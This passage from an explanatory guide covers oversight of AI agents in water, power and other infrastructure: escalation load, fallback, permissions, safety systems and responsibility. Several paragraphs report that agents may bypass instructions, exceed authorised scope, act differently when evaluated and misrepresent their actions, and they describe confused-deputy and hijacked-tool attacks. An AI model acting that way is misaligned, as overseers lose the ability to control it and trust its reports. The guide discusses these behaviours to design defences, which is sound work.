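| Total | 10,000 | 545 | 9,455 |

Only 47.5 of the 545 escalations, or about 9%, are real. Catching more faults would hardly change this, because a check that caught 99% of them would still produce about ten false alarms for every real one. To make half the escalations real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

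The check is still useful, because people review 545 actions instead of 10,000 and see nearly all the faults. At 4 minutes per action, the review takes 36 hours instead of 667. However, reviewers may get used to dismissing escalations. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract duty operators and can lead to further mistakes, and they advise comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives.

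A second check can help if there is time for one. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, and the company escalates only what both checks flag. About 64% of the 70 remaining escalations would then be real faults, but the company would miss about 5 faults a month instead of 2.5. A fault that could injure someone should go to a person after the first check alone.

### How many alarms a duty operator can handle

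Process plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades, and their standards offer a starting point. The main ones are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial companies, and ISA-18.2, an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The limits below come from the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the third edition and the other two standards.

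| Measure for one operator console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, steady running | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, during an upset | 10 or fewer | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (over 10 in ten minutes) | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | Over 2.5% |

The target reflects the roughly ten minutes a duty operator needs to assess a problem, act and see the process recover. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, the standards put the highest manageable long-term average at 12 alarms an hour, and base their targets largely on the experience of the companies that helped write them. The standards apply to process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre says other industries need to adjust them.

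Many consoles have exceeded these limits. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants met the target of less than one alarm per ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes for a similar group of 37 consoles.

Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two duty operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Lower rates can be harmful too. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where an explosion killed two people in 1998. Duty operators there routinely ignored the control room's 300 to 400 alarms a day. That rate is about two to three every ten minutes, only slightly above the manageable average if one person received them all.

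An agent's escalations add to the alarms a duty operator already has. If a console averages one alarm every ten minutes, its agents can add only about one more in that time before it reaches the limit. An escalation may also take more effort than an alarm with a familiar remedy. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets out the principle that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A message should go in the log instead of to the duty operator if the designer cannot say what the operator should do about it.

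### How long a case waits

A simple queue model shows why a small increase in escalations can cause long delays. One person who needs 4 minutes per case can handle 15 an hour. The average wait before the person starts on a case is

(share of time busy) ÷ (cases the person can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour).

At 12 cases an hour, the person is busy 80% of the time, and a case waits 16 minutes on average (0.8 ÷ 3 hours).

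| Cases per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | Under 3 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

At the false-alarm rate above, agents escalate 12 times an hour when they take about 220 actions an hour, and 14 times when they take about 257. The wait therefore more than triples when the agents' work increases by one-sixth.

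The model assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 minutes. It also assumes that one person takes the cases in order of arrival, does nothing else and answers every case. The average waits apply only after the rate has lasted long enough for the queue to settle, which could take longer than a shift at 14 cases an hour. If every case took exactly 4 minutes, the average waits would halve to 8 and 28 minutes. In a real control room, telephone calls and alarms would lengthen the waits, and a storm would bring cases in clusters.

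Some cases can also miss their deadlines even when the average wait is short enough. In the earlier overload example, the duty operator had 9 minutes for a 4-minute check, so the case could wait only 5 minutes. About 62% of cases wait longer than that at 12 cases an hour, and about 19% still do at 6 an hour. The software should therefore order cases by deadline and consequence. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority, since the label loses its value if most cases have it.

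At 14 cases an hour, a second person sharing the queue would cut the average wait from 56 minutes to about one. It is therefore worth calling in a colleague before the queue grows, provided the colleague has the same knowledge and authority.

### Who receives the case

An escalation should go first to the nearest person on duty who can both understand the problem and decide what to do. A senior manager may have more authority but know less about the problem. For example, a plant manager can close a water main but may know less than a technician about a faulty analyser. The escalation route should name posts on the current shift, not individuals, so that a message does not go to someone on holiday.

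Besides the usual contents of a handoff, the message needs to state the decision required, the deadline, and what will happen if nobody replies. "Chlorine reading abnormal, please advise" leaves the duty operator to work out all three. Acknowledging the message should not stop the countdown to the deadline, because someone may acknowledge it and then turn to another alarm before deciding.

### When nobody answers

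ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop by default when uncertain. This suits much office work, but in a physical process it can be dangerous to stop, hold the last setting or continue.

| Process | If the agent stops | If it holds the last state | If it continues | A reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing an outage request | The request may miss its deadline | The draft may become out of date | It may file the wrong dates | Stop, and warn the planner well before the deadline |
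| Dosing drinking water with chlorine | Untreated water may reach customers | The dose may be wrong when the flow changes | It may follow a faulty analyser | Conventional control at the last confirmed dose per litre, for a limited time |
| Cooling a server room | Equipment overheats | Cooling may be too weak as the load rises | It may reduce cooling because of a faulty sensor | Ordinary thermostat control |
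| Changing settings across a telecoms network | Some devices have new settings and others old ones | The mismatch remains | A fault may spread | Return to the last tested settings |

Engineers have to choose the default for each process and sometimes for each step. The right default may also change over time. A chlorine dose that is safe to hold for 20 minutes may not be safe to hold overnight.

A safety plan should not assume that someone will always answer. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that major-hazard sites rely on to prevent accidents. If a plan assumes that an alarm and a person's response will together fail less than once in every ten times they are needed (a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten), HSE treats the combination as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. The same caution makes sense when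 an AI agent's message replaces the alarm, although HSE did not write the guidance for agents.

### A worked example with conflicting chlorine readings

In this invented example, an agent adjusts the chlorine dose at a water-treatment plant. The target is 1.0 milligram per litre, and the utility's limits are 0.5 and 1.5. Two analysers measure the treated water as it enters a tank, and the water reaches the first customers 60 minutes later. Closing the tank's outlet and switching to a reservoir takes 10 minutes, so the Last Time To Decide is 50 minutes after the measurement.

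At minute 0, analyser A falls to 0.3 while analyser B reads 1.1. If the agent acted on A's reading and raised the dose by 0.7, but B were right, the water would contain 1.8, which is above the limit. If it averaged the readings, it would get 0.7 and detect no problem. The plant therefore has a fixed rule that escalates the decision to a person when the readings differ by more than 0.3 for two minutes. CISA and its partners likewise suggest using alternative sensor output to bring in a person.

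| Time | What happens | Who decides | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 2 | The rule blocks the agent's dose changes, and a conventional controller keeps the last confirmed dose per litre | Duty operator, who must order a hand sample | At minute 7, the case goes to the shift supervisor |
| Minute 18 | The hand sample shows 0.4, below the limit | Shift supervisor, who switches to the standby dosing pump | At minute 23, the case goes to the plant manager |
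| Minute 35 | A second sample shows 0.45, so the standby pump has not solved the problem | Plant manager, who must decide whether to close the outlet | At minute 45, the shift supervisor closes it under written authority |

Analyser A was roughly right. Analyser B's sample pipe had blocked, so B kept measuring old water, while a fault in the chlorine supply reduced the real dose. The default was reasonable at minute 2, but it could not keep the water safe because the plant did not deliver the correct dose set by the controller. The default therefore needed a time limit and an independent measurement.

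Each decision goes to the person with authority over its consequences. The duty operator can order a sample, and the supervisor can change pumps. Closing the outlet affects the whole town, because the reservoir holds only three hours' supply and low pressure would hamper firefighting. The plant manager must weigh closing it against supplying the water with a warning to boil it, and inform the authorities if the law requires it.

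The agent can still help by finding the maintenance records for both analysers or showing that the chlorine supply pressure has dropped. It should not be able to close the case, even if it is 95% confident that analyser A is faulty. The duty operator should be able to close it only after entering a hand-sample result. If the last ten alerts of this kind came from a dirty analyser, the operator will be tempted to assume that this one did too.

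## Permissions, safety systems and the return to manual operation

In the chlorine example, a fixed rule blocked the agent's dose changes before anyone had read the alert. Any agent that can act needs limits like this, because the people supervising it will sometimes be busy, absent or wrong. Permissions restrict what an agent can attempt. If a harmful command gets through, a separate protection system should prevent injury or damage, and staff need a way to keep the service running without the agent.

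### An identity of its own

Letting an agent use a planner's login is the quickest way to connect it to an outage system, but the log would then not show which of them made a change, and the company could not lock out the agent without locking out the planner. CISA and its partners advise companies to log an AI system under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts.

ASD's ACSC and its partners want this identity to be cryptographic. Each agent signs its requests with its own secret key. The outage system checks the signature before acting and proves its own identity to the agent, so that an impostor cannot collect the agent's requests. Companies weaken this arrangement if they share one key among several agents or leave it unchanged for years. Anyone who steals such a key can act under a trusted name, and the log will look normal.

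A valid signature proves that the sender holds the key, but not that the request is sensible or that the agent is unaltered. The agencies therefore also recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected code. If the language model runs on a supplier's servers, this proof may cover the utility's own program but not the model.

### Checking every action

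Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the rights its task requires. In one example from ASD's ACSC, a company lets an agent that installs software updates write to any file on the company's computers. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the IT group with authority over the logs.

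An AI agent can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its wide permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. In an outage system, for example, a contractor who may only read requests could ask an agent to cancel one. The system should therefore allow an action only if both the agent and the person who asked for it have permission to perform it.

The central checkpoint that the agencies recommend should also verify identity and permission at every request. In another of their examples, the system checks a customer-service agent's permissions only at start-up, and an attacker later takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on the old decision, the attacker can reach sensitive account functions, and then other agents that handle billing and refunds.

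For an agent that wants to move an outage from April to May, the checkpoint could apply five tests:

1. Is the signature valid, and is the agent in the company's registry?
2. May this agent amend requests for this line?
3. Did a planner approve these exact dates and this equipment?
4. Is the approval still in force?
5. Is the change within the agent's limit for the day?

If a request fails any check, the checkpoint refuses it and records the attempt. If the checkpoint itself breaks down, paperwork can wait, but equipment often needs uninterrupted control. The process must therefore be able to continue on conventional automation when the agent's commands stop arriving.

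Permissions should also expire. The agencies recommend credentials that last only as long as the job and that, for high-impact actions, the system issues just before use. An agent that amends 200 requests a year, taking up to 15 minutes for each, would need permission for at most 50 hours a year, but a thief could use a permanent credential for all 8,760. Short-lived credentials can cause problems if they expire partway through a series of commands to equipment, so the checkpoint should confirm before the first command that enough time remains to complete the series.

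### Sending data out without a way in

An agent that only gives advice needs no connection into the OT network. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the OT side sends out the data the agent needs through one-way transfers and a staging area that the company audits. For example, a server inside the OT network copies a pump's vibration readings to the staging area every minute, and the agent uses the copy to estimate when a bearing will wear out. A maintenance planner receives the estimate and opens a work order in the usual way.

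Some companies use a data diode, a device that can physically carry signals only one way, to ensure that data flows only from the pump to the agent. An attacker who took over the agent could read the copied data but not send a command to the pump. The attacker could still mislead the planner with a false estimate, so someone should check the estimate against the pump itself before replacing anything.

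This design rules out agents that adjust equipment, and it may be too slow for some kinds of advice. If a company wants an agent to send commands into OT, CISA and its partners say the new connection should pass through the existing buffer zone between the networks and need the same approval as other remote access. They also note that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Such a device could open a second way into OT, so buyers should ask whether it can run without a continuous connection to the vendor.

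### Why limits belong outside the model

A company could instead write its limits into the agent's instructions, for example "never raise the dose by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre". However, a language model treats an instruction as only one part of its input, and other parts, such as the task, the data or text planted by an attacker, may influence its actions more. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. A limit enforced outside the model blocks a forbidden command regardless of what the model produces.

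Written instructions are still useful because they reduce how often the agent attempts forbidden actions. If the checkpoint blocks an attempt, the agent's owner should find out why the instructions did not prevent it, even though no harm resulted.

External limits cover only what engineers have thought of. A limit on each pump's speed may still allow a combination of speeds that drains a reservoir. The company can reduce this risk by also setting limits on measured results, such as the reservoir's level, and blocking further changes when a reading approaches its limit.

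### Protection systems

A dangerous command can get past the permissions, for instance because an engineer entered the wrong limit. Protection systems, which are separate from normal control, guard against this by forcing a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold, as a relay does when it trips an overloaded line. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on such equipment working correctly.

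IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process industries such as chemicals. These systems consist of a sensor, a device that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve or switch that acts. On a water main, such a system might stop the pump when the pressure reaches 10 bar. The standard grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). On average, a SIL 1 system must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed, a SIL 2 system less than once in every 100, and a SIL 3 system less than once in every 1,000.

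It would be hard to show that a language model meets SIL 3. Even the simplest statistical test would require about 3,000 representative trials with no failures to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the supplier then updated the model, those trials would provide little evidence about the new version. A pressure trip is much easier to assess because it has one input and one action, and engineers have failure records for its parts.

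CISA and its partners likewise warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, and add that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

AI can still control equipment that a conventional safety system protects. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, which covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it provides information for engineers but sets no requirements.

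A safety system gives much weaker protection if it is not independent of the agent. Suppose an agent orders a dangerous pressure twice a year, and the pressure trip fails in one case in 100. A dangerous pressure would then occur about once in 50 years. But if whatever caused the bad order also disables the trip in one case in ten, perhaps because the agent and the trip rely on the same faulty sensor, a dangerous pressure would occur about once every five years.

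The protection system needs its own sensor, its own logic and its own valve or switch. The agent should have no permission to change the protection system's settings, bypass it or reset it after a trip. The agent should also have no indirect way to weaken the protection system. For example, an agent that schedules maintenance might keep postponing the pressure trip test because it interrupts pumping.

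Even an independent protection system does not guarantee that service continues. If it stops a pump, a town may lose its water supply. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line shifts the current to other lines, which may then overload. Protection systems also do not catch errors that cross no physical limit, such as filing an outage request for the wrong month.

### The alarm failure of 2003

A return to manual operation depends on someone noticing that the automation has failed. On 14 August 2003, the alarms failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and nobody there realised it for more than an hour. The largest blackout in North American history followed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes the sequence of events.

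| Time | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalled | Nothing; the system had no alarm for its own failure |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company called about a line that had tripped and reconnected | It had no alarm or record of the event |
| 14:41 | The main server failed, and its programs moved to the backup | IT staff got an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup failed too, because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved | IT staff got another page but did not tell the duty operators |
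| 15:05 | A major transmission line tripped | The duty operators did not know |
| 15:08 | IT staff restarted the main server, and its checks showed every program running | The alarms were still frozen, and IT staff did not ask whether they worked |

The duty operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. When other companies called to report trouble, FirstEnergy's staff discounted the reports on the basis of their own outdated information. Some of the control room's paper charts had also gone flat because their pens kept repeating the last valid reading, but there is no sign that anyone noticed.

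For most of this time, the rest of the system continued to collect correct data and could still control the grid. If duty operators had known about the failure, they could have checked the screens one by one, although slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that, according to investigators, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The operators did not know that manual action was needed.

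The software failure was only one cause of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions of people and organisations, and expressly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. After losing a generating unit at 13:31, before the alarms stalled, FirstEnergy did not study what a further failure would do to its grid.

That failure did not involve AI, but an agent that reports only exceptions can fail in the same way. If it sends nothing for an hour, the duty operator cannot tell whether nothing is wrong or the agent has stopped working.

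### Fallback step by step

Suppose an agent is moving water between two pressure zones. It opens a connecting valve at 02:10 and is due to start a pump at 02:12 and close a second valve at 02:15, but the agent fails at 02:11.

1. **Detect the failure.** A monitor outside the agent can check for a regular signal, but the signal may continue after the agent has stopped doing useful work. At FirstEnergy, the restarted server looked healthy while its alarms were frozen. A better test feeds in a simulated low-pressure reading every ten minutes and confirms that the alert reaches the duty operator's screen. The monitor should also compare the agent's results with fixed thresholds, because an agent can respond promptly and still be wrong.

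2. **Withdraw the agent.** The duty operator revokes its credentials at the checkpoint instead of asking it to stop. This must also cancel its queued commands and the rights of any further agents it has created. Staff keep its logs and memory for the investigation.

3. **Establish the system's state.** The local controllers hold the present settings while staff read the valves, pumps and pressures from the instruments, or send someone to look. The agent's own record shows what it tried to do, which may differ from what happened. Staff mark anything they cannot confirm as unknown.

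4. **Return to conventional automation or manual control.** The new controller should start from the actual settings, since a sudden jump in pump speed could damage the pipes. It should not be a copy of the failed agent with the same memory, because the fault may move with it, as it did between FirstEnergy's servers.

5. **Reconcile half-finished actions.** The first valve is open, the pump is off, and the second valve is also open. The duty operator can finish the sequence, reverse it or leave it for the moment. Reversing is not always safe, because pressures have changed since the first step. If the agent sent the pump command but got no reply, nobody should repeat it before checking the pump. Staff also have to correct any messages the agent sent to other organisations.

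6. **Decide on a restart.** Engineers look for the cause and replay the failure on a test system. If they cannot find the cause, they may go back to an earlier version that worked. The shift supervisor lets the agent run without control at first, with new credentials and current data. Duty operators then confirm that its alerts reach them, a check that FirstEnergy's IT staff skipped.

### What happens to manual skills

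Manual control is a realistic fallback only if staff can still do the work. CISA and its partners warn that OT staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. More direct evidence of this skill loss comes from studies of pilots and doctors.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If control rooms are similar, duty operators will remember how to open a valve but may lose track of the state of the network.

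A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at endoscopists, doctors who search the bowel with a camera for growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

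The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or season may have affected the result. The review calls the result an early signal and found no other direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) later found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

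| Group | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group improved with AI, but after the AI was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from the starting level once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the group's seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so this result is less certain.

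The Norwegian trial does not rule out a somewhat smaller loss than the one in Poland. For the experienced group, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, or 5 percentage points. The studies also measured performance under different conditions, since the doctors in Poland were switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas those in Norway had stopped using it altogether.

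Neither study covers a duty operator who has not done a job for a year. The endoscopists still moved the camera and searched for themselves while the AI was on. An agent that takes over a whole task leaves people with less practice, so the loss of skill could be greater, but these studies cannot show by how much.

### Drills and staffing

The pilot study suggests that a drill should test whether staff can both work out what is happening and use the controls. The drill can build on the simulator exercise for handoffs. To recreate the problem from 2003, the instructor could freeze the agent's alerts without warning and measure how long the duty operator takes to notice. The operator would then have to deal with a half-finished sequence without the agent's summary. The company should also run an occasional quiet shift without the real agent, since a simulator cannot show whether a local controller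 in the field still works.

These studies do not establish how often operators should practise. The Polish decline appeared within three months, which is a weak but reasonable argument for starting with quarterly drills and adjusting the frequency based on the results. For 20 duty operators, three-hour drills would take 240 hours of staff time a year, plus the instructors' time.

Staffing depends on how much work returns to people when the agent fails. Suppose an agent runs 12 pumping stations, and under manual operation each would need 5 minutes of a person's attention every half hour, or 60 minutes in total. If each operator can be busy for at most 70% of that half hour, which is 21 minutes, the utility needs three duty operators (60 ÷ 21 ≈ 2.9). If only one is normally on shift, it has to find two more.

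Those two people may need 45 minutes to arrive and 15 to understand the situation. If detecting the failure takes another 10 minutes, conventional controllers or stored water must keep the service going for 70 minutes. If a utility's reservoirs would last only 40 minutes without pumping and its local controllers cannot run the pumps, it needs more people on shift. It also cannot count on borrowing staff from a neighbouring utility, because a fault in a shared supplier's software could affect both.

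### When manual operation is no longer possible

Operators cannot perform some tasks manually, however much they practise, such as balancing load on a grid within milliseconds. Manual control can also become impossible gradually, as a utility removes its local control panels, loses the last employees who used them, or connects so many batteries and small generators that no crew could adjust them individually.

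The fallback must then be a conventional controller, a reduced service or a safe shutdown. The company has to maintain and test the conventional controller for as long as it uses the agent, even if years pass without a failure. The business case for the agent should include the cost of this work.

An agent can also make an existing fallback useless by running equipment closer to its limits. Suppose conventional control can safely run a power line at 80% of its rating, while the agent's faster adjustments allow 95%. If the agent fails while the line is at 95%, staff must quickly remove load equal to 15% of the rating. If they can remove only 10% before the line overheats, the agent should never load the line above 90%.

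### Widening and reducing an agent's permissions

A company learns about an agent's faults more safely if it gives the agent few permissions at first. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend phased deployment, with access and autonomy that grow or shrink according to continuous evaluation. CISA and its partners want tests to begin on dedicated test equipment, continue on realistic systems that are not in service, and only then move to live operation. The agencies cite no trials that compare this approach with others. For the agent that runs pumps, the phases might be:

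| Phase | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Test system | Control a simulated water network | It handles recorded faults and storms, and fallback works |
| Shadow running | Read live data and record what it would have done | Engineers compare its choices with those of staff, and it meets targets set in advance |
| Approval before action | Send commands that a duty operator has approved | Independent checks find few errors, and reviewers catch most of the planted ones |
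| Supervision within tight limits | Adjust a few pumps by itself | It has a good record in all seasons, and staff have taken over successfully in drills |
| Wider limits | Adjust more pumps, over a larger range | Checks and drills continue at the new limits |

During shadow running, the company sees only the results of what its staff did. If the agent would have chosen differently, engineers need a simulation to estimate which choice was better.

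Targets should be set before the trial starts, so that managers cannot later pick whichever figure improved. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, with few false alarms. An agent that is safe but misses such targets should probably be removed, because it adds complexity without enough benefit.

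The number of trials limits what the company can conclude. As in the earlier example, if none of 300 decisions is harmful, the true rate of harmful decisions could still be 1%. If one is harmful, the true rate could be about 1.6%. At 20 decisions a day, the agent would reach 300 in 15 days, but those days might all be dry and mild. The company should therefore set a minimum number of decisions and list the conditions that the record must include.

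Test results can also be too favourable. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when evaluated and may misrepresent what they have done. Some of the evidence should therefore come from unannounced checks of ordinary work, using equipment readings instead of the agent's reports.

The company should reduce permissions faster than it widens them, because an unnecessary reduction usually only causes delay. If an agent tries to exceed its permissions or gives a false account of its actions, it should return to needing approval before it acts until engineers find the cause. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that software should restrict permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. The company should also reduce permissions if the agent's accuracy declines, which can happen after a change to the physical process, such as a new pump.

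Al-Refai and colleagues propose a framework for agents modelled on aviation and car safety, where the proof required depends on the possible harm. No such scheme exists yet for agents in infrastructure, so each company has to set its own thresholds.

A new version of the language model should go back to shadow running, because the earlier record is of a different system. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, the company has to run the pumps without the agent.

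## Responsibility when an agent's action causes harm

Permissions, reviewers and protection systems make an agent less likely to do serious harm, but some harmful actions will still get through. "Responsible" has several meanings, and different people and companies can be responsible for the same action depending on which is used.

### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

Suppose a summer storm overloads a power line. A grid company's agent proposes opening a circuit breaker to shift power to a second line, and the duty operator approves. The integrator, the firm that connected the agent to the company's systems, had given the agent the second line's winter rating of 1,000 amperes instead of its summer rating of 800. The second line overheats and trips, cutting power to 8,000 homes and a frozen-food warehouse for four hours.

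| Meaning | Question | Likely answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | Whose act or omission contributed? | The integrator, the agent and the duty operator, along with the storm |
| Being answerable | Who must explain what happened and put it right? | The grid company, and within it the agent owner |
| Being to blame | Who fell short of what one could reasonably expect? | The integrator, if an ordinary test would have revealed the wrong rating |
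| Being liable to pay | Who bears the cost in law? | The grid company, the integrator or an insurer, depending on the contracts and the law |

The grid company has to explain the blackout even if its staff did nothing wrong, because it chose to use the agent and its customers had no say in that choice. The duty operator helped to cause the blackout but may not be to blame. The integrator may be mostly to blame but pay little if its contract limits its liability. The agent can produce a text about what it did, but it cannot compensate anyone or fix the arrangements that let it act.

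The statement "the duty operator approved the switching" describes a cause but does not establish who was to blame. The two are easy to confuse because in everyday accidents one person, such as a driver who runs a red light, often fits all four descriptions.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

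1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about that behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer determines how it works, and a user with correct instructions determines what it does.
3. A machine that learns from experience changes its behaviour during use. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can then fully predict or control it, however careful they are.
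4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither of them meets the condition.
5. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible in their place.

Society would then have to either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the gap. The third step needs some adjustment for agents built on language models, because the model usually stays the same between updates. An agent is still hard to predict, since its actions also depend on chance, its memory and whatever text it reads.

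Critics reject the move from the third step to the fourth, arguing that people who choose to deploy, configure and supervise a machine remain responsible for it. An employer cannot predict everything a new employee will do, but can foresee the kinds of mistake a beginner makes and limit the damage. The grid company could not have known that its agent would propose opening that breaker that afternoon, but it knew that agents sometimes work from wrong data, and it decided what the agent could do without an independent check. They conclude that someone who puts an unpredictable machine in charge of something dangerous understands that choice well enough to be held responsible for it.

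This reply is convincing for most of the failures an infrastructure operator is likely to meet, since government agencies have publicly described them. It is less convincing when nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm and everyone took sensible precautions. Nobody is then to blame, but that is also true of some accidents with ordinary machines. The gap is mainly in blame, because the company can still owe an explanation and the law can still make it pay.

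A more common difficulty is dividing responsibility among several parties who each made a small, defensible choice. Sharma and Pursiainen write that delegating operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, infrastructure owners and the system itself. In the storm example, the agent supplier might have assumed that the integrator would check the ratings, and the grid company might have assumed that the supplier had done so. An investigator can still identify the choices each party made.

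### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to divide, the person closest to the accident may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system, a human operator who had little control can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

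One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators on duty to believe that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident also criticised their training, the procedures and the design of the control room. Elish's cases show how blame can shift towards the operator, but she chose them as illustrations, so they cannot show how often this happens.

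#### Thirty seconds to approve

Suppose the duty operator in the storm had 30 seconds to approve the agent's proposal before it lapsed. The screen showed a predicted load of 920 amperes on the second line, or 92% of its rating, but did not show which rating the agent had used. That load was 115% of the summer rating.

It is fair to blame the duty operator for approving only if four conditions held:

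- *Knowledge.* The operator knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. The figure of 92% looked normal, and nothing on the screen suggested a mistake.
- *Time.* The operator could have found the mistake before the deadline. If a proper check takes 4 minutes, 30 seconds allows an eighth of it.
- *Authority.* The operator had the right to refuse without asking anyone. Here the operator did.
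- *A real alternative.* Refusing would have led to something better than approving, at a cost the operator could bear. The operator could have refused this proposal and dealt with the overload by hand. But if the agent sends 150 proposals in an eight-hour shift, checking each one properly would take ten hours, so nobody could refuse every proposal they had no time to check.

Blaming the duty operator for the wrong rating would be unfair, because they had authority but lacked the knowledge and the time. If the first line could carry its overload for 15 minutes, the grid did not physically require the 30-second limit, and someone chose it when making decisions about the software. It would be fairer to blame a manager who set the limit knowing that a check takes 4 minutes.

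The conditions apply to a particular mistake rather than to the whole job. If the screen had also displayed a tag showing that a crew was working on the breaker, the duty operator could have read it in a second or two, and refusing would plainly have been right. An operator who approved anyway would deserve some blame, even with only 30 seconds to decide.

Responsibility can also depend on what happened earlier. A duty operator who has approved such proposals for months could have told the supervisor that the time limit was too short. If the operator said nothing, even though such reports normally led to changes, they share some responsibility for the arrangement. If they did report it and the supervisor kept the limit, that share passes to the supervisor. Both the company and its staff therefore have a reason to keep these reports.

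### From model developer to duty operator

At least five parties can contribute to one action by an agent. Each has control over something different.

| Party | What it controls | What a contract can assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and testing of the model; when a version changes or ends | Warning of known faults and of new versions |
| Agent supplier | The agent's tools, built-in instructions, default settings and logs | Correction of defects, preservation of logs, help during an incident |
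| Integrator | Connections to the company's data and equipment | Tests before handover; the cost of faulty connections, usually up to a limit |
| Infrastructure operator | Whether to use the agent, its permissions, staffing and time for review | Service to customers, coordination with neighbouring companies, insurance |
| Duty operator | Individual approvals, refusals and stops | Following procedures and reporting problems, under an employment contract |

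A contract can settle in advance who investigates a fault, who pays for the repair and who must hand over records. This is worth doing because uncertainty about these duties also slows the response to an incident. In the grid scenario by Thapa and colleagues, an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and unclear responsibility between vendor and operator is one of the weaknesses in the company's response.

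Contracts have less effect on people who did not sign them. The warehouse owner never agreed to the terms between the grid company and the integrator, so those terms alone cannot remove the owner's legal claims. The grid company also cannot normally sign away its statutory duties. And a contract cannot make someone to blame for a decision they did not control. Even if the grid company writes in its procedures that the duty operator "verifies every proposal", the operator still has only the same 30 seconds.

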